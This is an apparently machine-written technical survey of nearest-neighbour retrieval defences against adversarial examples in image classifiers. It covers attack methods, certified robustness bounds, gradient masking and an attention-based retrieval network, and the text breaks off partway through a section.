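# Nearest-neighbour retrieval from external image and text databases as a defence against adversarial examples

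## Adversarial examples, nearest-neighbour classification and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Most research concerns image classifiers, where the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and researchers have proposed many defences since.

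Some defences against adversarial examples classify an incoming image by searching a database for the most similar stored images. They use the labels of those images, or predictions that the model computed for them beforehand, instead of the model's prediction for the incoming image. The database may be the model's own training set or a separate collection. The largest, used in a system from Facebook AI, held about 50 billion web images. How well these defences work depends on the attacker's method and on what the attacker knows about the search.

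### How attackers construct adversarial examples

A classifier with parameters $\theta$ assigns a score to each class, and a loss function $L$ measures how badly the scores fit the correct label $y$. Training lowers the loss by changing the parameters. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by changing the image $x$, within a limit:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x',y)$$

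Here $d$ is a distance between images and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, set up the problem this way. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, give essentially the same definition for CLIP, a network that places images and text descriptions in one space. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three common choices for $d$: $L_0$ counts the altered pixels, $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. None of them matches human perception exactly.

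The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on this. It moves every value by the same amount in the harmful direction:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))$$

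They also explained why small changes to an input can have a large effect on the output. If a model computes a weighted sum of $n$ input values, with weights of average size $m$, then shifting each value by $\epsilon$ can move the sum by $\epsilon mn$, so the effect of a tiny shift in each pixel grows with the number of pixels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with $\epsilon=0.25$ (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1) made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

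Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this sort. If a step takes the image outside the budget, PGD moves it back inside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the runs ended at similar loss values. They conjectured from their experiments, without proving it, that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. PGD became a common test for new defences.

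The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p+c\,f(x+\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $f$ falls to zero once the network outputs the class that the attacker wants. A search over $c$ finds a good balance between the two terms. The best version of $f$ uses the logits, which are the network's raw class scores before their conversion into probabilities. This detail turned out to matter a good deal.

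An attacker who sees only the model's final label can still use the Boundary attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), described in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves towards the original image in small random steps, rejecting any step after which the model gives the correct class again. Even without gradients or scores, its median squared perturbation on the ImageNet classifier VGG-19 (ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) was about half that of the gradient-based Carlini-Wagner attack, though the perturbation from DeepFool, another gradient-based method, was smaller than both.

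### Classification by nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier finds the $k$ stored items closest to the input. In the plain version that Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) describe in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, it then takes a majority vote of the items' labels. Suppose that $k=5$ and that the six stored images closest to a photograph of a cat are at distances 0.8 (cat), 0.9 (cat), 1.1 (dog), 1.2 (cat), 1.5 (dog) and 1.6 (dog). The classifier counts only the first five, so it labels the photograph a cat by three votes to two. Suppose an attacker then alters the photograph so that the distance to the cat at 1.2 increases to 1.7 while the other distances stay the same. The dog at 1.6 is now among the five nearest images, and the classifier labels the photograph a dog by three votes to two.

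Some systems average the model's stored predictions instead of counting labels, which can change the result. If the model gave each of the three cats a probability of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, and each of the two dogs 0.05 for cat and 0.95 for dog, the averages are 0.38 for cat and 0.62 for dog. The photograph is then classified as a dog even without an attack. Dubey and colleagues also give confident predictions more weight in the average. This reduces the influence of stray images that their search sometimes returns and that fit none of the classes, because the model spreads its probability for such images over many classes.

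Distances between raw pixel arrays are a poor guide to content, since two pictures of the same object can differ in almost every pixel. Most systems therefore use a feature extractor $\phi$, usually a trained classifier without its last layers, to turn each image into a feature vector. They then rank each stored image $x'$ by its squared distance from the query $x$, $\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|^2$. In *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhao and Cho (2018) point out that searching by raw pixels would make retrieval extremely robust to any perturbation too small to see, but may lower accuracy on unaltered images. Searching by features helps accuracy but gives the attacker a neural network to target.

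Comparing the input with every vector in a large database takes too long. Approximate search is faster but sometimes misses a true neighbour. Locality-sensitive hashing, for example, sorts vectors into buckets so that close vectors tend to share one, then searches only the buckets where the input falls. According to Dubey and colleagues, modern approximate search takes milliseconds even over billions of images.

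### The argument for the defence

An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours is a list of 150,528 numbers, and most such lists look like static. Images that could occur naturally form a tiny part of the space of all such lists, and researchers picture that part as a thin curved surface called the image manifold. The case for retrieval rests on three premises: adversarial perturbations push an image off the manifold, the nearest stored neighbours of the altered image still lie on it, and those neighbours mostly belong to the right class. If all three hold, replacing the image with its neighbours amounts to projecting it back onto the manifold, where the classifier is reliable.

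Dubey and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations move an image off the manifold because no physical process could have produced the altered picture. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, use a related idea, that a prediction deserves trust when nearby training points support it and that adversarial examples lack this support. But some adversarial examples stay on the manifold. Zhao and Cho cite an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which two classes lay on two separate spheres, so the manifold was known exactly. Adversarial examples existed both on and off the spheres. Projection onto the manifold cannot repair an image that is already on it.

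The assumption that the neighbours lie on the manifold is close to true by construction when the database holds only untouched photographs. It is no longer safe once outsiders can add or alter items, an attack called poisoning.

The defence depends most on the claim about class. In one example from Zhao and Cho, the search still returned mostly fish after an attack on a photograph of a fish, although the species sometimes changed. This is encouraging, but the attack may not have targeted the search. An attacker who can steer the feature vector can also steer which neighbours the search returns, and natural photographs then lead to the wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that if two images that look identical get very different representations inside a network, distance in its feature space cannot reliably measure visual similarity. The retrieval systems built since then,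 and the attacks on them, test each of the three premises.

### What the attacker knows

Reported robustness depends heavily on what the attacker knows, but researchers use the terms for this inconsistently, especially "gray-box". *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) uses it for an attacker who knows the classifier completely but is unaware of the defence. A recent survey, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025), uses it for an attacker who does not know the classifier's architecture. Dubey and colleagues use it in three different ways within one paper.

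| Where "gray-box" appears | What the attacker has | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | The classifier's architecture and parameters | Knowledge of the defence |
| Zhao and Cho | The whole system apart from retrieval | The database and the search engine |
| Dubey and colleagues, formal definition | Partial information, such as the training data | Direct access to the classifier |
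| Dubey and colleagues, main experiments | The same classifier that the defender uses | Knowledge of the defence |
| Dubey and colleagues, later experiments | The defence and part of its database | The rest of the database |
| Gupta and Passerone | Training data for building a substitute model | The target's architecture |

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. In a defence-unaware attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example against the bare classifier, or a substitute for it, and then submits it to the defended system. A substitute works because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. In a defence-aware attack, which many authors call adaptive, the attacker designs the attack to account for the defence, but may or may not have the database. A white-box attacker has the model, the defence and the full database. For k-NN, white-box access includes the database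 because, as Sitawarin and Wagner observe, the stored examples play the same role as the weights in a neural network.

### Putting perturbations on one scale

Researchers also measure perturbation size in different ways, so their budgets must be converted to a common unit before their results can be compared. A convenient unit is the root-mean-square (RMS) change per pixel value, in steps of 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

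Dubey and colleagues divide the Euclidean length of the perturbation by that of the image, and their main tests use a ratio of 0.06. Guo and colleagues use the same ratio, as does Orhan (2018) in *A Simple Cache Model for Image Recognition*. This ratio equals the RMS change in pixel value divided by the image's RMS pixel value, because the number of pixels cancels. For an image with an RMS pixel value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the RMS change is therefore 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03, or about 7.6/255. For a darker image with an RMS value of 0.3, it is only about 4.6/255.

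Zhao and Cho report a normalised mean squared distance, taken from *Foolbox* (2017), a library of attacks by Rauber, Brendel and Bethge. Foolbox divides pixel values by their allowed range and then averages the squared differences, so the square root of the distance is the RMS change. A distance of 0.0001 corresponds to an RMS change of 0.01, or about 2.5/255, and the strongest setting in Zhao and Cho's ImageNet tables, 0.0004, corresponds to 5.1/255.

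A third convention limits the largest change to any value. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, common in tests on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, allows an RMS change of at most 8/255. That is close to the budget in the web-image tests, but the threats are not identical, because an attacker with an $L_2$ limit may concentrate the change in a few places.

### Gradient masking and adversarial training

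A defence can block an attack without removing the adversarial examples. In gradient masking, the gradients become useless to the attacker, but misclassified images still exist close by. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, is a clear example. It cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner traced the effect to very large inputs to the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. These inputs push the probabilities almost exactly to 0 or 1, so the gradient nearly vanishes. Carlini and Wagner scaled the inputs down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images.

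Nearest-neighbour systems are prone to the same problem. A small change to the image usually leaves the set of neighbours unchanged, so the vote stays constant and its gradient is zero. The vote jumps only when one neighbour replaces another, so an ordinary gradient attack has no direction to follow. Zhao and Cho write in a footnote that they believe their non-differentiable search engine adds to robustness against white-box attacks. Guo and colleagues also count non-differentiability among the strengths of their defences, one of which rebuilds the image from its nearest neighbours in a database of small patches.

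Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that such obstacles offer little protection against an attacker who plans for them. If a defence transforms an image into something very similar, the attacker can run the transformation as normal but compute the gradient as if it had changed nothing. The gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. They examined nine defences from a 2018 conference using this and related techniques. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The accuracy of Guo and colleagues' defence fell to 0% at an RMS change of 0.005, about 1.3/255. Sitawarin and Wagner attack a k-NN vote by replacing the sharp cut-off between neighbours and non-neighbours with a smooth curve, which restores a gradient.

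Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of masking: one-step attacks outperform iterative ones, black-box attacks outperform white-box ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss, or an attack that may change the image without limit fails to reach 100% success. The last should be impossible, since the attacker could substitute a different picture. Orhan reports that direct attacks on one retrieval-only classifier produced no adversarial images, so it is more natural to suspect masking than perfect robustness. The Boundary attack is a useful check because it does not need gradients.

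Adversarial training survived the same examination. It generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly, which Mądry and colleagues write as a minimisation around the attacker's maximisation:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The set $S$ contains the permitted perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues had used FGSM for the inner step and reduced the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead and reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest white-box attacks; Athalye and colleagues obtained 47% and did not refute the claim. These figures are modest for a ten-class problem and apply mainly to the type of perturbation used in training. The method was also difficult to scale to ImageNet at the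 time. Adversarial training nevertheless became the usual standard of comparison, because it still improved robustness when attackers designed their attacks with it in mind.

A defence that withstands one attack may still fail against another, so accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robustness, and a loose one if nobody has designed an attack for that defence. In Fu and Zhang's comparison, a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255 cuts CLIP's accuracy on a set of food photographs from 83.9% to 0.7%. An adversarially fine-tuned version keeps 13.9%, and COLA, a defence that adjusts feature vectors without any retraining, keeps 63.8%. But Fu and Zhang describe the same standard attack for every method and none tailored to COLA, so the gap between 13.9% and 63.8% may partly reflect the lack of a tailored attack.

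## How much perturbation a plain nearest-neighbour classifier tolerates

A plain nearest-neighbour classifier has a robustness guarantee that follows from distances alone. Take $k=1$, so that the input $x$ receives the label of the closest stored item. Let $r_1$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest item of the right class, and $r_2$ the distance to the nearest item of any wrong class, with $r_1<r_2$. If an attacker moves $x$ by a distance $t$, the triangle inequality means that no distance to a stored item changes by more than $t$. The right-class item is then at most $r_1+t$ away, and every wrong-class item is at least $r_2-t$ away. The label therefore stays the same as long as

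$$t<\frac{r_2-r_1}{2}$$

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, prove this bound and use it to certify predictions. It holds against every attack, including future ones. But it assumes that the database stays fixed and that the search finds the true nearest items, so it does not automatically apply to approximate search.

The bound allows for an attacker who moves directly away from the right item and directly towards the wrong one at the same time. That is possible only if $x$ lies on the straight line between them. For Euclidean distance, the points equally far from a right-class item $a$ and a wrong-class item $b$ form a flat boundary, and the exact distance from $x$ to it is

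$$\frac{\|x-b\|^2-\|x-a\|^2}{2\|a-b\|}$$

Suppose $x=(0,0)$, $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,3)$. Then $r_1=1$ and $r_2=3$, so the simple bound guarantees a distance of 1. The exact distance is $(9-1)/(2\sqrt{10})$, or about 1.26, and the attacker reaches the boundary at $(-0.4,\,1.2)$. In general, the exact distance is the simple bound multiplied by $(r_1+r_2)/\|a-b\|$, a factor that is never less than 1.

Adding a right-class item to the database can only reduce $r_1$, which strengthens the guarantee, while adding a wrong-class item can only reduce $r_2$, which weakens it. A single mislabelled image very close to $x$ is enough to remove the guarantee.

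Sitawarin and Wagner searched MNIST by raw pixels and classified 96.8% of unaltered test digits correctly. They certified 81% of the test digits against every perturbation of Euclidean length below 0.5, and 41% against those below 1. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so a length of 1 corresponds to an RMS change of 1/28 per pixel, or about 9.1/255.

### Majority votes

Similar reasoning applies to a majority vote with two classes and an odd $k$. A class needs $m=(k+1)/2$ votes to win, so the right class wins exactly when its $m$-th nearest item is closer to the input than the wrong class's $m$-th nearest item. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the distances from the input to these two items, respectively. A perturbation of length $t$ changes each distance by at most $t$, so the right class still wins if $t<(s_2-s_1)/2$.

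In the earlier example, the stored cats were at distances 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2 from the photograph, and the dogs at 1.1, 1.5 and 1.6. With $k=1$ the guarantee is $(1.1-0.8)/2=0.15$. With $k=3$ it depends on the second-nearest cat and dog and rises to 0.3, but with $k=5$ it depends on the third-nearest of each and falls to 0.2. A larger $k$ protects against a stray wrong-class item near the input, but makes the result depend on right-class items further away. With more than two classes, the guarantee remains valid if all the wrong classes are treated as one, but it may be too cautious.

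### Why a feature extractor weakens the guarantee

Most retrieval systems compare feature vectors, while the attacker's budget applies to pixels. Suppose that the feature extractor $\phi$ can stretch distances by at most a factor $L$, so that $\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\le L\|x-x'\|$ for all images. A pixel perturbation of length $t$ can then move the feature vector by up to $Lt$, and the guarantee becomes

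$$t<\frac{r_2-r_1}{2L}$$

with $r_1$ and $r_2$ now measured between feature vectors.

Suppose $r_1=4$ and $r_2=10$. If $L=2$, the guarantee is $(10-4)/(2\times 2)=1.5$, which on an MNIST digit is an RMS change of about 13.7/255. If $L=25$, the guarantee falls to $(10-4)/(2\times 25)=0.12$, or about 1.1/255. Multiplying every feature by ten would not improve the guarantee, because both the gap $r_2-r_1$ and the stretch factor $L$ would grow tenfold.

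Sitawarin and Wagner estimated how much several MNIST networks stretch small changes to their input, averaging over 1,000 test digits. The average factor was 26.2 for an ordinary classifier, 37.8 for a network trained to cluster each class tightly, 1.8 for an adversarially trained classifier, and 1.5 for an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. These averages cannot serve as $L$ in a certificate, because $L$ must be a limit that holds everywhere. Networks with lower averages were generally harder to fool with a gradient attack, although one variant of the autoencoder had a low average and was still not especially robust.

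To obtain an actual certificate, Sitawarin and Wagner trained an autoencoder whose encoder has $L=1$, and ran 1-NN on the output of each of its layers:

| Where the search takes place | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Average certified length | Share certified below 0.5 | Share certified below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 96.8% | 0.96 | 81.0% | 40.6% |
| First layer | 97.0% | 0.86 | 80.0% | 35.7% |
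| Second layer | 97.2% | 0.78 | 76.5% | 26.8% |
| Third layer | 97.5% | 0.43 | 35.1% | 0.1% |
| Narrowest layer | 97.5% | 0.39 | 26.7% | 0.01% |

The encoder never increases distances, but it does shrink them, so the gap between $r_1$ and $r_2$ narrows from layer to layer. The deepest layer is less than one percentage point more accurate than raw pixels, and its average certificate is less than half as large. The encoder therefore needs to keep the classes far apart as well as have a small $L$, which is difficult when two images of different classes look alike.

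A gradient attack on the first-layer version needed an average perturbation of 1.82, about twice the certified 0.86. They differ partly because the bound is loose and partly because the attack does not always find the shortest perturbation.

### Exact attacks and their cost

For a classifier that searches in the input space, the tolerated perturbation can be computed exactly. Every stored item has a Voronoi cell, the region of inputs closer to it than to any other stored item. In Euclidean space each cell is convex and has flat faces, at most one for each of the other $n-1$ items. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) uses these cells to construct an optimal attack. For every cell with a wrong label, the attack finds the point closest to the input $x$, a convex optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. It then keeps the closest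 of these points. No shorter perturbation can succeed, so the distance from $x$ to that point is the exact robustness radius.

Larger values of $k$ make the method impractical. The classifier's output is constant on each region where inputs share the same $k$ nearest neighbours, and $n$ stored items may produce up to $\binom{n}{k}$ such regions. With 2,000 stored items, that is up to 2,000 regions for $k=1$, about 1.3 billion for $k=3$ and about 265 trillion for $k=5$. Yang and colleagues therefore offer an approximate version that examines only the regions around the 50 nearest items with a different label. It always returns a real adversarial example, but possibly not the closest one.

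An exact attack and an approximate one were tested on nine two-class datasets, with perturbation size measured as the largest change to any feature. For 1-NN, the approximate attack came within 0.003 of the exact one on every dataset. Older methods needed much larger changes. On MNIST ones and sevens, compressed to 25 features, the exact attack needed an average change of 0.070, compared with 0.161 for moving the input straight towards wrong-class items and 0.251 for a black-box attack. Testing with only the black-box attack would therefore have overestimated the classifier's robustness more than threefold.

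In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) timed the method on full-size MNIST threes and fives, with 2,000 stored digits. For $k=1$, the exact attack took about 30 hours for 100 test digits, and the approximate attack found equally short perturbations in 2 hours. The approximate attack took 11 hours for $k=3$ and 44 hours for $k=5$, but it no longer found the minimum, since a gradient attack found slightly shorter perturbations in both cases within five minutes.

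Neither version works when a neural network computes the features. The cells still have flat faces in feature space, but the corresponding regions of pixel space have curved boundaries and may not be convex. Exact robustness figures therefore exist for small databases searched directly in pixel space, but not for the large systems that use learned features.

### More data when labels are uncertain

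Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, study how robustness changes as the database grows without limit. They consider two classes and assume that the data have a smooth density and that the probability of each label varies continuously across the input space. If $k$ stays fixed and both labels have some chance of occurring at $x$, the robustness radius at $x$ shrinks to zero.

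Suppose that items near $x$ have the right label with probability 0.9 and that $k=5$. Five neighbouring items all have the wrong label with probability $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. If a small region around $x$ contains a million separate groups of five, about ten of them will contain only wrong labels, and the attacker needs only to move $x$ into one of those. As the database grows, such groups appear closer to $x$. Accuracy on unaltered inputs does not reveal this problem, since with the same label noise everywhere, even 1-NN would approach an accuracy of 82%, against 90% for the best possible classifier.

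The problem disappears if $k$ grows fast enough with the number of training examples, $n$. Wang and colleagues prove that when $k$ is at least of the order of $\sqrt{dn\log n}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, k-NN becomes as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always chooses the more probable label. The averages over neighbours are then reliable everywhere at once, so an attacker can no longer find a group of neighbours whose labels happen to be misleading. But the required $k$ is large. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, with $d=784$, the formula gives about 22,700 even before multiplication by a constant, while each digit has only about 6,000 examples. Wang and colleagues leave open whether $k$ must grow this quickly.

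As a practical alternative, they keep $k=1$ and remove some items from the database. They first label an item as trusted if a large majority of its neighbours share its label and the same is true of every stored item within a chosen radius $r$. In their test with 2,000 stored points, the settings imply a vote among about 157 neighbours with at least 95% agreement. They keep all the trusted items, then remove as few others as possible until no two items with different labels lie within $r$ of each other.

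For large databases, Wang and colleagues prove that the pruned classifier has a robustness radius close to $r$ wherever data are dense and one label is clearly more probable throughout the surrounding region. They tested it against two white-box attacks. It beat ordinary 1-NN and adversarially trained 1-NN on a two-dimensional synthetic dataset and on an abalone dataset with seven measurements per shell. On MNIST ones and sevens, where the data are sparse for 784 dimensions, it was slightly less accurate under small perturbations and more accurate under large ones.

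Yang and colleagues simplify the pruning by keeping the largest possible set in which items with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. If an input lies at distance $s$ from a kept item of its own class, every kept item of another class is at least $2r-s$ away, so the guaranteed tolerance is at least $r-s$. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds the largest set efficiently. With three or more, finding it exactly is computationally hard, but an approximate solution still keeps the classes at least $2r$ apart.

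Yang and colleagues ran their exact attack on 1-NN and found that this pruning increased the average distance to an adversarial example on all nine datasets, by factors from 1.19 to 4.69. On MNIST ones and sevens the factor was 1.39, compared with 1.06 for Wang and colleagues' rule. Adversarial training reduced the distance on eight of the nine datasets, probably because the added adversarial examples brought items with different labels closer together. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) later gave formal guarantees for the simpler pruning method in the large-sample limit. In these results, extra data help if $k$ grows with the database or if the conflicting items are removed.

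### More data when the classes are separate

The outlook is better if every natural image has one certain label and the classes do not touch. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, model each class as its own manifold and define a boundary halfway between the manifolds. Let $R$ be the shortest distance from any manifold to this boundary, and suppose that the attacker can move a natural image by at most $\epsilon<R$. The altered image is then at least $2R-\epsilon$ from every other class. If every natural image has a stored image of its own class within distance $\delta$, the altered image is at most $\epsilon+\delta$ from a correct neighbour. The 1-NN decision is therefore safe when

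$$\delta\le 2(R-\epsilon)$$

apart from possible ties at the limit. With $R=1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the stored images may leave gaps of up to $\delta=1$. More data help here because they reduce $\delta$, and the tolerated perturbation approaches $R$.

The shape of the Voronoi cells explains the result. When stored images cover a manifold densely, each cell is narrow along the manifold, because other stored images are close by, but extends far in directions off the manifold. An image perturbed off the manifold therefore tends to stay within the cell of a correct neighbour. This supports the basic argument for retrieval, at least when distances in the search space reflect the separation of the classes.

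Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare this with an idealised form of adversarial training that guarantees correct answers only inside a ball of radius $R$ around each training image. This training needs $\delta\le R-\epsilon$, so its images must lie twice as close together as those for 1-NN. In an example with two parallel flat manifolds of dimension $q$, it needs at least $2^{q/2}$ times as many images as 1-NN, which is over 1,000 times when $q=20$. Real adversarial training may generalise beyond these balls, so the comparison does not show that 1-NN needs less data in practice. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), by the same researchers, replaces the balls with Voronoi cells so that the training attack can search a larger region around each image.

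Even 1-NN needs a very large number of stored items for dense coverage. On a 12-dimensional unit cube, a regular grid that brings every point within 0.25 of a stored item needs about 12 billion items. Halving that distance multiplies the number by 4,096. The number depends on the dimension of the manifold, not the number of pixels, but a manifold of natural photographs could have many more than 12 dimensions.

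### Intrinsic dimension

In *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016) measure dimension by how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If the local intrinsic dimension (LID) at $x$ is 10, doubling the radius of a small ball around $x$ multiplies the expected number of items inside it by about $2^{10}$. When the LID is high, most neighbours are therefore almost equally far from $x$, and moving $x$ slightly can change their order by distance.

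Suppose that the attacker wants the $k$-th nearest item to become the nearest, and moves $x$ straight towards it. Amsaleg and colleagues prove that, for a large enough database, it is sufficient to cover slightly more than the fraction

$$1-(2k)^{-2/\mathrm{LID}}$$

of the distance. The result concerns expected ranks, assumes that the distribution and its LID vary smoothly around $x$, and applies to fractions below one half. For the tenth neighbour, the fraction is about 37% at an LID of 12.9, the average that Sitawarin and Wagner estimated for MNIST pixels. It is about 6% at an LID of 100. Amsaleg and colleagues (2020), in *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack*, extend the analysis to search rankings, including attacks that push an item down the list.

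Extra data do not reduce the LID, which is a property of the distribution, but they do bring the $k$-th neighbour closer, so the same fraction of its distance is shorter in absolute terms. Amsaleg and colleagues consider only the order of the neighbours and ignore their labels, which is why this seems to conflict with the result for separate classes. Changing the order can cause an error when a wrong-class item is among the nearest, but it does no harm if classes are well separated and the database is dense, because the nearest items then all have the right label.

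Feature extractors can lower the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) while amplifying small changes to the input. In Sitawarin and Wagner's measurements, the ordinary MNIST classifier reduced the average LID from 12.9 to 8.5 but amplified small changes by a factor of 26. The adversarially trained classifier reduced the LID to 6.5 and amplified them by a factor of only 1.8.

### Certifying a network by adding noise

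Ordinary networks have no useful known limit on stretching. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, create one by averaging. Their method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image many times, computes the feature vector of each noisy copy, and takes the mean:

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)}[h(x+z)]$$

Here $h$ is the original feature extractor and $g$ the smoothed one. The noisy copies of two similar images largely overlap in distribution, so their average vectors are close even if $h$ is very sensitive. If no vector from $h$ is longer than $F$, the stretch factor of $g$ is at most $F\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$. With $F=1$, this is about 8 for $\sigma=0.1$ and 0.8 for $\sigma=1$.

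Wu and colleagues could insert this factor into the distance bound, but a more precise calculation of the overlap gives a larger certified radius:

$$2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac12+\frac{r_2-r_1}{8F}\right)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are distances between smoothed vectors and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If $F=1$, $\sigma=1$ and $r_2-r_1=0.5$, the radius is about 0.31.

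Wu and colleagues cannot compute the average exactly, so they estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies and subtract a safety margin from $r_2-r_1$. With their 128-dimensional features and a permitted failure probability of 1%, the margin is about 0.07, and it would be about 0.22 with 10,000 copies. The method does not certify an image if the margin is at least as large as $r_2-r_1$. This happened to about 4% of the images in their main setting, and to 14% with 10,000 copies, even though the estimated nearest neighbour had the right class.

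The main test used photographs of products for sale online, from 1,000 classes that the network had not seen in training. It measured the share of photographs with a correct nearest neighbour and a certified radius above a given value. Low noise certified many photographs at small radii but none at large ones, while high noise extended the range of certified radii but lowered the share at small radii. Training the extractor on noisy images improved the results in every setting, and feature vectors with more dimensions also helped.

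The certified perturbations are nevertheless small. The networks produce vectors of length 1, so $r_2-r_1$ cannot exceed 2 and the radius cannot exceed about $1.35\sigma$. At $\sigma=1$, the strongest noise tested, this limit is equivalent to an RMS change of about 0.9/255 across the 150,528 values of a photograph. The main tests of the web-image defence allowed changes of about 7.6/255 for an image with an RMS pixel value of 0.5. Certifying perturbations that large would need far more noise, which would obscure most of the picture.

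The guarantee also covers only $k=1$, and Wu and colleagues leave larger values to future work. The stored images need the same smoothing as the query, and processing one image took about three minutes on a single graphics processor. At that speed, one processor would need about 285,000 years to process a database of 50 billion images.

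## A network that classifies a blend of retrieved images

A plain nearest-neighbour vote counts every retrieved image equally, however poorly it matches the input. A neural network can learn how much weight to give each one, but the distance guarantees for plain voting then no longer apply. *Retrieval as a defense mechanism against adversarial examples in convolutional neural networks* (Zhao, Li and Cho, 2018) tests an early version of such a network on photographs of house numbers. *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks against Adversarial Examples* (Zhao and Cho, 2019) describes the full system and tests it against seven attacks.

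### How the network forms the blend

The network contains two feature extractors. One of them, $\phi'$, is trained beforehand, stays fixed and serves only the search, which returns the $K$ stored images $x'_1,\dots,x'_K$ closest to the input $x$. The other, $\phi$, produces the vectors that the network goes on to classify. The network scores each retrieved image by how well it matches the input:

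$$\beta_k=\phi(x'_k)^\top U\,\phi(x)$$

Training sets the values of the matrix $U$. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network uses them to average the retrieved vectors:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{e^{\beta_k}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_j}},\qquad P(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\phi(x'_k)$$

This kind of learned weighting is called attention. The final layers, $g$, then classify the blend $P(x)$ instead of the input's own vector $\phi(x)$.

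The convex hull of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted averages. For three vectors in a plane, the hull is a triangle. Zhao and Cho treat the hull as a small piece of the image manifold, because an average of feature vectors from a deep network often corresponds to a plausible image. Finding the point of the hull closest to $\phi(x)$ would take too long with hundreds of dimensions, so the network learns weights that lead to correct classifications. The blend is not necessarily the closest point.

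Suppose the search returns two cats with feature vectors $(3,1)$ and $(2,1)$ and a dog with $(0,3)$. Let the input's vector be $(1,\,0.5)$, let $U$ be the identity matrix, and let $g$ output "cat" whenever the first number is larger than the second. The scores are 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The blend is about $(2.49,\,1.18)$, so the network outputs "cat".

An attacker who moves the input's vector to $(0,1)$ changes the scores to 1, 1 and 3. If the search still returns the same three images, the dog's weight becomes 0.79, the blend moves to about $(0.53,\,2.57)$, and the network classifies it as a dog. If the third image had been another cat at $(2.5,\,0.5)$, the whole triangle would lie on the cat side. No change in the weights could then alter the classification, so the attacker would have to change which images the search returns.

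Keeping the blend inside the hull protects the final layers from feature vectors unlike any they saw in training. The retrieved images may still belong to the wrong class, and $g$ may misclassify some points between them.

### Local mixup and random selection

Zhao and colleagues acknowledged in the early paper that their classifier did not work well on some blends of neighbouring images. Ordinary training exposes $g$ only to the blends that the attention weights produce, which cover a very small part of each hull. An attacker may find errors in the rest of the hull.

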